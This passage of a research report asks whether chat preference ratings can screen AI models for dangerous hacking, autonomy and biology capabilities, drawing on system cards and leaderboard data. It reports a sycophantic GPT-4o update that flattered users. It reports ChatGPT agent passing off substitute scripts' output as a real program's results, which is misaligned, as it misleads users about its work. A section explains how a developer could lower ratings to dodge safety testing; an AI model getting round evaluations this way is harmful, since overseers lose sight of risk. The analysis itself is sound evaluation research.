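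The survey's median forecasts were within four points of the strong-elicitation forecasts on Cybench and SWE-bench, and were much closer than those forecasts to the actual result on RE-Bench. Forecasting from the ratings therefore had no visible advantage over surveying a few hundred interested people.

### Why the hacking forecast was too low

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen. Nearly all the models used to fit their curves had improved mainly through larger and better pretraining. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were new and could become much better agents than the old relation between ratings and scores implied. Some members of the team thought the forecasts were too cautious for this reason.

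Another possible explanation for the low forecast is that ratings rose faster than the straight line predicted. In the simplified example, the line gives a rating of about 1416 for a leading model released when Opus 4.6 was, which the S-curve converts to 63% on Cybench. Arena's 2026 list rates Opus 4.6 at 1505, which the same S-curve converts to 91%, much closer to the model's actual score. If so, most of the error came from predicting the rating and little from converting it into a hacking score.

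This matters because a developer deciding whether to test a finished model can measure its rating instead of predicting it. But the calculation is fragile. Ratings across the whole list may have shifted between early 2025 and 2026 as models and voters changed. The curve also passes through only two points, and the version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given nearly 100% at either rating.

### The same model with better tools

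In Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best published result with the same model, and therefore the same Arena rating, was 62.2%.

Better tools and more effort raised this model's SWE-bench score from 33% to 62.2%, which is equivalent to a gain of about 97 rating points. This estimate uses an S-curve through the simple agent's scores with Claude 3 Opus (14.8%, rated 1247) and o1 (34.2%, rated 1335). At the leading models' pace of 71 points a year, 97 points is 16 months of progress, and it is more than most new releases change a rating.

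Extra attempts have a similar effect on hacking scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench with ten attempts at each task, while TakeOverBench lists 55%. The new model still made a large difference, since Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten. Forecasters therefore have to state how much elicitation they assume, and an attacker may put in more effort than the tester did.

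Once a model exists, there is little reason to predict its Cybench score from a rating, because a developer can run the test. Complete Cybench runs in early 2025 cost between about $6 and $266 depending on the model, according to Princeton HAL's leaderboard. A screening metric would save much money only if it predicted the results of slower work, such as simulated attacks on whole networks or trials with people.

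A model can score well on a hacking benchmark and still fail at full simulated attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in one of Google's hacking tests, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. That score was above the alert threshold, where Google looks more closely because a model may soon reach a capability threshold. But Gemini 3 Pro then solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the capability threshold.

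On RE-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was 27% above the human expert level but below Google DeepMind's alert threshold for AI research. One capability threshold behind that alert is fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Even with a perfect forecast of a RE-Bench score, a developer would still have to judge how success on a few self-contained tasks relates to doing a research team's whole job.

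## GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models: people preferred one, the danger tests ranked another higher

The models behind the 2025 forecast had improved mostly through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's releases between December 2024 and February 2025 allow a comparison between pretraining and a newer approach. GPT-4.5, the company's largest model at the time, had more pretraining than GPT-4o and extra tuning for conversation. OpenAI trained three others, the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and deep research, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs such as correct solutions.

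OpenAI built all of these models and ran many of the same dangerous-capability evaluations on them, so the releases come close to a natural experiment. However, the models also differed in size and in the tools they could use. Deep research, for example, was an early version of the o3 model that OpenAI had adapted to search the web and run code.

### How people rated the models

Before the launch of GPT-4.5, OpenAI had testers compare its answers with GPT-4o's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives three win rates for the new model, 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0%, which Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, explains are for different classes of query. The rating formula can be turned round to convert a win rate p into a lead in points:

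d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The three leads are about 48, 94 and 49 points. At the pace of 71 points a year from the earlier forecasting example, they equal 8 to 16 months of progress.

Public voters agreed with the testers. GPT-4.5 took first place on the Arena after about 3,200 votes (Sharma, *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!*, 2025), which put it above both o1 and o3-mini. In the ratings the forecasters had used a few weeks earlier, o1 was at 1335 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was at 1285. OpenAI at first offered deep research only inside ChatGPT, so Arena visitors could not vote on it.

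People who judged GPT-4.5 by its benchmark scores were less impressed. Fortune (2025) quoted the AI sceptic Gary Marcus calling it "a nothing burger". Two former OpenAI employees told the magazine that the company had meant this model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the expected leap in ability.

### How the models did on the danger tests

OpenAI publishes its safety test results for each major model in a document called a system card. The table below combines results from OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), *o3-mini system card*, *Deep Research System Card* (2025) and, for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025). The main figures are for models with their safety training, and the figures in brackets are for test versions without it. Some GPT-4o and o1 figures come from adding or subtracting the differences that OpenAI reports.

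| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research | GPT-4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 41% | 59% | 53% | 55% (62%) | 56% |
| Laboratory protocols | 16% | 24% (22%) | 23% (18%) | 28% | 18% (18%) |
| WMDP biology | – | 86% | 86% | 90% (90%) | 85% (83%) |
| Hacking, high-school level | – | 46% | 61% | 82% | 53% |
| Hacking, university level | – | 13% | 21% | 55% | 16% |
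| Hacking, professional level | – | 13% | 21% | 47% | 2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 31% | 41% or 48% | 39% or 61% | 68% | 38% (35%) |
| Tasks for an autonomous agent | – | – | – | 78% | 40% (25%) |

The virology test has 350 multiple-choice questions about experiments that have gone wrong. In the protocol test, the model reads a laboratory procedure containing a serious error and writes the correction in its own words. Scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42% on the protocol test, well above every model. The hacking challenges are capture-the-flag problems like those in Cybench, and a model gets credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds. The agent tasks include setting up a server that runs another AI model. Deep research could browse the web during the biology tests but not during the hacking challenges in the table.

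People preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, and it also did better on danger tests of virology, laboratory protocols and software repair. The two models had similar training apart from the amount of pretraining, so this gives some support to using ratings to compare successive models of the same kind.

Arena rankings and the danger tests mostly disagree when GPT-4.5 is compared with the reasoning models. GPT-4.5 ranked above o1 on the Arena but scored lower on professional-level hacking, software repair and both laboratory tests. OpenAI itself says GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of these evaluations. The widest gap was in professional-level hacking, where GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the challenges and deep research solved 47%.

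The size of a rating gain was also a poor predictor of the gain in dangerous capabilities. In the forecasters' figures, o1 was rated 50 points above GPT-4o, about the same as the lead testers gave GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o on two of the three classes of query. Yet o1 beat GPT-4o's laboratory-protocol score by 8 percentage points, while GPT-4.5 beat it by only 2. In virology their gains over GPT-4o were closer, at 18 and 15 points.

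GPT-4.5 did beat some reasoning models on individual tests. It scored higher than o3-mini on virology and slightly higher than o1 on the two easier levels of hacking. It also tied with deep research, at 72%, on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up in a laboratory or from colleagues. In general, it came closest to the reasoning models on tests of knowledge.

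GPT-4.5, the most popular model, scored at or near the top in tests of persuasion. In one game, it conned GPT-4o into handing over money in 57% of conversations. In another, it tricked GPT-4o into saying a codeword 72% of the time, against 24% for deep research. A version of o3-mini without safety training had scored 79% and 73%, respectively, in earlier runs. Both games are played through conversation, so it makes sense that a good conversationalist would do well. But OpenAI was already reconsidering how it tested persuasion, and by April 2025 its policy tracked only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*.

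### Official risk ratings

OpenAI's safety policy at the time had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. It allowed the company to release a model rated medium or below once safeguards were in place.

| Model | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cybersecurity | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Deep research | Medium | Medium | Medium |
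| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Low | Low |

The summary page of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* gives the ratings in the last row. Deep research was the first model OpenAI had rated medium for cybersecurity. GPT-4.5 had the best public rating but was in the lowest category for both cybersecurity and autonomy. o3-mini, which voters liked less, was a level higher for autonomy. None of these differences stopped a release, and all four models had the same rating for biology.

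The biology ratings do not show the large effect of safety training. On long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the test version of GPT-4.5 scored between 0% and 59% across the stages. The version with safety training refused to answer and scored 0% on every stage. Safety training also lowered deep research's scores from more than 20% on every stage to 0% on all the physical stages.

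### Whether the tests were fair to GPT-4.5

Different tools explain part of the gap in autonomy. o3-mini scored 61% on software repair with OpenAI's internal tools, but only 39%, almost the same as GPT-4.5, with an older open-source set. OpenAI also reported two scores for o1, first 41% and later 48%.

Other autonomy tests separated the models much less. GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini and deep research each won at least a bronze medal in 11% of a set of machine-learning competitions. On paid freelance programming tasks, GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1. o3-mini completed none of the code changes taken from OpenAI's own projects, because it kept trying to use a tool that didn't exist. METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for a week and ran quick experiments using agent software designed for o1. It estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes and placed the model between GPT-4o and o1.

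Differences in testing are less likely to explain the gap in hacking scores. OpenAI describes the same setup for GPT-4.5 and deep research, with a Linux computer, standard hacking tools and 16 attempts at each challenge. It made special adjustments for the test version of deep research, but the version with safety training is the one that scored 47%. The scores for o1 are less comparable because OpenAI later repaired or updated some of the challenges, though fewer than a tenth.

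### Why voters and tests ranked the models differently

OpenAI describes two separate ways to improve a model: pretraining, which adds knowledge and intuition, and reasoning training, which helps with complex problems in science and logic. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-4.5 fit this description. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1 and 15% for o3-mini. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and o3-mini scored 87.3%.

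Arena votes favour the first kind of improvement. Most conversations on the site are short, and voters usually choose an answer without running any code or carrying out any plan, so a knowledgeable, well-written answer has an advantage. Testers inside OpenAI found GPT-4.5 "warm, intuitive, and natural".

Reasoning training rewards correct answers, and someone reading a response can easily miss whether it is correct. To train deep research, OpenAI used many tasks with known correct answers, which a computer could grade automatically, and open-ended tasks, which another model graded against a list of criteria. Hacking challenges resemble the tasks with known answers, since a model either finds the hidden text or doesn't.

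Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets 95% of its steps right and another gets 98% right. Someone comparing single answers would rarely notice the difference. But if a task has 30 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model succeeds 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% of the time and the second 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the gap depends on how well they notice and correct them. OpenAI found that o1 could fix errors in its own code but sometimes stuck with a strategy that had already failed.

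The mix of requests can hide even a large advantage. Imagine that a reasoning model wins 80% of votes on hard problems but 45% on everything else. If one request in ten is a hard problem, its overall win rate is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 45% = 48.5%

It would then rank about 10 points below a model that it easily beats on hard problems. It would rank higher only if hard problems made up more than one in seven requests.

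### Reasoning models also rose on the Arena

Voters didn't consistently dislike reasoning models, which weakens the case against ratings. In late March 2025, Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Chatbot Arena, 40 points ahead of GPT-4.5 (Sharma, *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump*, 2025). It did especially well in mathematics but also in creative writing. o1 had already been rated well above GPT-4o. Reasoning models can be better at conversation too, which fits the general finding that better-rated models tend to be more dangerous.

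Very different models can have nearly the same rating. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed GPT-4.5 at 1441, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o at 1440, o3 at 1439 and a version of GPT-5 set to reason at length at 1437. With a two-point difference, voters would choose GPT-4.5 over o3 about 50.3% of the time. Yet the early version of o3 inside deep research had solved 47% of the professional hacking challenges, while GPT-4.5 solved 2%. That version of o3 had extra training for web research, so its scores may not match those of the o3 that people voted on, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

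These ratings also differ from the ones published in early 2025, so the 1441 can't be compared directly with o1's earlier 1335. A developer who saw only the October ratings would have had no reason to test o3 more thoroughly than GPT-4.5.

### Votes on hard prompts, coding and mathematics

The Arena also ranks models separately by type of request. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reports that when GPT-4.5 joined the site, it led the rankings for hard prompts, coding and mathematics, despite o3-mini's much higher AIME score in mathematics. This suggests that the problem isn't only that voters ask too many easy questions, because the reasoning models should then have led these three rankings.

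Some of this may have been noise. If a tenth of the first 3,200 votes were about mathematics, the category had only 320, and the usual margin of error on a win rate near 50% would be about 5.5 percentage points, or 38 rating points. The Arena also gives models with close scores the same rank. In the October list, four models rated from 1441 to 1451 shared first place. GPT-4.5 may therefore have been tied with a reasoning model in mathematics, but even a tie would have hidden the difference that the contest problems showed.

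A March 2025 update to GPT-4o suggests that category rankings can change a lot without a new reasoning model. According to Geekflare, the update moved GPT-4o from 14th to 2nd in mathematics and from 7th to 1st on hard prompts. It may have improved the model's mathematics, but voters judged the answers by reading them, and limiting the votes to harder questions doesn't give voters the time or expertise to check a long solution.

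Pairwise voting can work better with qualified voters. In its biology tests, OpenAI had 46 experts compare models' answers with other experts' answers to questions about the laboratory work behind biological threats. They preferred the answers from the test version of o1 to the human experts' answers in 75% of comparisons on accuracy and 80% on ease of carrying out the procedure, while GPT-4o was roughly level with the human experts. These votes separated the reasoning model from the older chat model. But they required thousands of judgements from specialists and a version of o1 that would not refuse, so they were one of the expensive tests that a screening metric is supposed to help evaluators avoid.

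## Ratings that rose without a matching rise in ability: Llama 4 and GPT-4o in April 2025

Voters had good reason to like GPT-4.5, which knew more than the models it beat. In April 2025, people also liked two models largely for their manner. One was a special version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on the Arena in place of the version it released. The other was a GPT-4o update that OpenAI began withdrawing three days after finishing the rollout.

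### Meta's experimental chat model

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open model in early April. In its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which placed second. LMArena added the downloadable model, a different version, within days, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

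A later leaderboard, from 18 May, gives an idea of the gap in points. Tencent's technical report *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) reproduces it. The models sharing 21st place were rated 1307 to 1310, so a model in 32nd place was probably below 1307, at least 110 points behind the experimental version. With that gap, voters would prefer the experimental version at least 65% of the time.

LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, including the prompts, answers and votes. The version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised new rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and no rule expressly forbade customised versions, as heise's *Meta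 cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta's head of generative AI denied that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions and blamed the mixed early results on services that were still setting the model up.

Benchmarks suggest that a rating of 1417 was too high for this model's ability. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the released model a general capability score of 132, the same as DeepSeek-V3, which had an Arena rating of 1315 on the May list. Artificial Analysis, a company with its own benchmark index, put Maverick only slightly behind DeepSeek's newer March 2025 model, which was rated 1369. The experimental version's rating was about 100 points too high by the first comparison and 50 by the second. Both scores are for the released model, so they don't rule out that the experimental version was more capable, but tuning a model to please voters is unlikely to make it so.

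Neither Meta nor LMArena reported a dangerous-capability result for the experimental version. The passage of Meta's model card quoted by ConductAtlas lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among its critical risk areas but contains no scores.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April OpenAI began rolling out an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too much. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

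OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so training now favoured responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The company had checked the update in several ways before launch:

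| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None in the launch process |

Some expert testers were worried about a change in the model's tone and style, but none named flattery as the problem. OpenAI had only these impressions as a reason to hold back the update, and it launched because the trial users had reacted well. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

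The trial included side-by-side preferences, a kind of helpfulness rating that a developer might use for screening. OpenAI didn't report the size of the gain or any dangerous-capability result for the update. It says it checks "potentially frontier" models for cyberattack and bioweapon risks. The update had a safety problem, but tests of hacking or virology would not have found it.

Earlier changes to GPT-4o had already raised its ratings a long way. OpenAI says its five major updates since May 2024 focused on personality and helpfulness. In the figures from early 2025, the August 2024 version was 50 points below o1. On the May list, the March 2025 version was 58 points above o1 (1405 to 1347), though o1 hadn't changed. That relative gain of 108 points is about 18 months of progress at the earlier pace of 71 points a year. The comparison is rough because OpenAI sold the August version to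 software developers and used the March version in ChatGPT. Some of the gain may also be real ability.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

Developers can test unreleased models on the Arena under false names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on the main site before the Llama 4 launch, and that Google had ten in the same three months. They combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, and collected another 5,800 contests from the live site to identify the disguised models. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Arena.

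A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score gets a higher rating on average, even if all the versions are equally good, because chance raises some scores and lowers others. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. As Arena pointed out in reply, a 17-point difference is ordinary noise, since the margins of error were around 20 points either way.

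How much a developer can gain this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

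Arena's figure is about right for identical models. On the May list, a model with 2,838 votes had a margin of error of about 11 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 5.6. The highest of 50 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and

2.25 × 5.6 ≈ 13 points

But developers usually test versions that differ. Suppose the true appeal of 27 versions varies with a standard deviation of 25 points. The most appealing version would then be, on average, 2.0 standard deviations, or about 50 points, above the mean. This gain would persist with new votes because people do prefer that version. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so the difference in appeal was probably real, though one pair is weak evidence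 of the typical spread.

Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. Users benefit if the most popular version is also the most useful. But the rating gain would be misleading in screening for dangerous capabilities if the versions had the same abilities and differed only in manner.

Developers also receive unequal amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test the effect of such data, they trained three copies of a small model on mixes with different shares of Arena conversations. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena requests.

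| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

By the rating formula, a rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a gain of about 200 points, while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. This is the most direct evidence here that training can improve a preference score without improving general ability. Arena objected that no human voted, and the gain on the real site could well be smaller. MMLU is also a limited check because it mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, which a short period of extra training is unlikely to increase.

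### Correcting for length, layout and tone

The Arena has a statistical method for separating a model's writing style from the rest of its appeal. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that it adds style to the calculation that produces the ratings. In simplified form, the chance that model A beats model B becomes

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g·z)))

where a and b are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers and g is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, z starts as the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as almost equal, while 20 and 40 count as very different. The site estimates a, b and g together from the votes, then ranks models by their strengths alone.

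Length mattered far more than layout. Its effect was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points.

The correction changed many places in the August 2024 ranking:

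| Model | Original rank | Rank after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 11 |

Two of these pairs also appear in the forecasters' data on hacking. Voters had rated GPT-4o mini above GPT-4 Turbo, but it didn't score higher at hacking. After the correction the two models tie for 11th place, which would have removed that false alarm. The correction doesn't help with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was rated only slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus but was much better at hacking, because it narrows the gap between their ranks from ten places to six.

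Correcting for length and layout moved the experimental version of Llama 4 only from second place to fifth. LMArena then also corrected for emojis and tone, using another AI model to label each answer's tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, while the number of emojis made almost no difference. With these added corrections, the experimental Llama fell further and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

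The correction can also be too large. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and more accurate, and the calculation could count some of that accuracy as a style effect. LMSYS acknowledges this and says randomised trials would be needed to settle it.

Replacing voters with AI judges does not avoid the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that such judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.

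### The Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena's rules now address the Llama 4 problem. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a public score for a model before its release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

Developers may still test several private versions and withdraw any of them. At first, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* marked a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and removed the label after 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, the site has marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for lucky scores, but a developer can still pick the version that people like best.

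Arena has also changed which votes it counts and what it measures. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began filtering out people with abnormal voting patterns in September 2025 and that November added a separate ranking based on the 5.5% of requests that demand the most expertise. In May 2026 it began correcting some votes for a bias towards the answer on the left. A month later it opened Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks by signs such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval.

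Agent Arena may be closer to dangerous-capability tests than chat votes are, because one of its measures is how reliably a model uses the command line. Its measures are still changing, however. Until September 2026, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score well on responding to corrections.

### False alarms and ratings held down on purpose

If a developer had to run the expensive tests whenever a new model gained 50 rating points, tuning for style alone could trigger them, and the developer would spend weeks testing a model that was no more dangerous than the last. Chance is less of a problem at this threshold, because with about 3,000 votes for each model, the margin of error on the difference between two ratings is about 16 points. A 20-point threshold would be much more vulnerable to noise.

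A developer that wanted to avoid the tests could use the same methods in reverse. If a new model would normally gain 60 points, making its answers shorter by one standard deviation would cut the gain by about 43 points, to 17, and the model would escape testing. The developer could also try several private versions and submit the one that voters liked least. After launch, it could change the system prompt to make the answers longer again without changing what the model can do.

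In the cases above, developers had a strong reason to raise their ratings, since a high place on the leaderboard is good publicity. A screening rule would give them a reason to lower their ratings, particularly when testing would delay a launch. Lowering them would be even easier with a company's private ratings, because the company chooses the testers, the requests and the older model for comparison.

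An outside body could stop the simplest tricks by requiring the developer to submit the version it will release, as Arena does, and by correcting the ratings for length. But the experimental Llama lost only three places after the first style correction, so a developer could probably still make a model much more appealing in ways that the correction doesn't measure.

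## The biology decisions of 2025: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

The experimental Llama 4 model and the flattering GPT-4o update pleased people without any reported gain in dangerous ability. Over the next three months, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model it thought might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. OpenAI did the same in July for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs. It was the first product OpenAI had classified as "high" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). Neither company cited chat ratings as a reason for the stronger safeguards.

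### Why Anthropic could not clear Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy sets a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic focuses its own tests on biology because a pandemic could do the most harm.

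In Anthropic's most direct test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average of 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released alongside Opus 4) 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. The table compares these and other results from Anthropic's system card with those of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

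| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning trial, score relative to internet-only group | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× |
| Long virology task 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.83 | Safe below 0.5, worrying above 0.8 |
| Long virology task 2 | – | 0.64 | 0.72 | Safe below 0.5, worrying above 0.8 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
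| Creative biology questions | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 | No clear limit |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was barely within the range Anthropic considered acceptable. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points for that average. The upper limit is harder to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI point out that a fivefold gain on 25% would be a score of 125%.

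In the two long virology tasks, the model worked as an agent on the steps needed to obtain a virus. Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 on both, mostly because it designed genetic sequences better. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Opus 4 still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers, and everyone in the planning trial made critical errors too.

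The other tests showed little change. Opus 4 outperformed the experts on one fewer weapons question than Sonnet 3.7 had, although Anthropic considers the human grading of that test unreliable. If Anthropic had run only the question-and-answer tests, it would have had much less reason to worry about Opus 4.

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that the model had. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to apply the stronger safeguards to the next model to become its most advanced, whether or not tests showed they were necessary. General ability therefore helped determine which model got the safeguards, and Sonnet 4 launched without them. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights, and filters that block a narrow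 range of help with biological weapons.

### What tools added to ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family of models as o3. OpenAI gave it a visual browser, a terminal for running code and access to users' files and other data. The results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) are mostly close to those of earlier models:

| Test | Against earlier models | Against experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
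| Virology troubleshooting | No better | Above the average of 40%, but so was GPT-4o |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | Best so far | Below the median of 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | Some gain from browsing | Above the 80th percentile (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Long questions on making a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, like o3 with browsing | – |

The biosecurity group SecureBio chose ten very difficult questions on which tools might help. They required a thorough search of the scientific literature, and o3 usually got them wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. A model no better than o3 would get four or more right about 5% of the time by luck, so this is fairly good evidence of a real gain on questions of this kind. On 25 selected virology questions that didn't especially need web searches, the agent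 did no better than o3.

When the agent couldn't install a program for designing proteins, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse requests, and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could save graduate students and researchers days of reading, but they found errors that could waste months of a moderately experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

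OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for high capability. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because its earlier models had already been close to that threshold. OpenAI reasoned that recent gains might each look minor but could together take a model over it. A screening rule that compares each model only with the one before it would miss this gradual progress. To detect it, the developer would have to compare each new model with the last one that went through the full set of tests.

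Chat votes on o3 could not reflect any of these changes, because voters compare written answers and the agent's advantage came from finding and combining sources. If OpenAI had used o3's rating for the agent, it would have seen no gain. The tools made much less difference in hacking and AI research, where OpenAI found the agent about level with o3.

### Whether chat ratings would have picked out these models

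Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the Arena in late March, two months before Opus 4 came out. OpenAI's o3, released in April, was probably also near the top when Opus 4 came out, since it was within two points of GPT-4.5 on the October list. A rule that required biology tests for any model that took first place would have flagged Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, but it would have flagged Opus 4 only if voters preferred it to Gemini. Anthropic's explanation of its decision gives no Arena position for Opus 4, so this case can't settle whether the rule would have worked.

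It is also unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a false alarm. Ho and Berg found that Google DeepMind had published less thorough biology evaluations for Gemini 2.5 Pro than Anthropic had for Opus 4. Companies rarely run each other's private tests. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, for example, but nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. Opus 4 may have been the first Claude model to trigger stronger safeguards partly because Anthropic had tested more thoroughly.

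OpenAI's own models allow a better comparison. In August 2025, OpenAI also decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as high-capability in biology, which it had not done for GPT-4.5 or o3. Yet all three were within four points of each other on the October Arena list, so a rule requiring a clear Arena gain over o3 would not have flagged GPT-5.

### How closely biology scores follow general ability

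General ability seems to predict biology test scores better than chat ratings do. In the 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, general ability had a correlation of 0.875 with scores on the biology part of WMDP. The evidence is less direct for harder tests about practical work.

The best known of these is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose questions often combine text with images of an experiment. Each question lists several statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. With five statements, someone guessing at random would succeed about once in 32 tries. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

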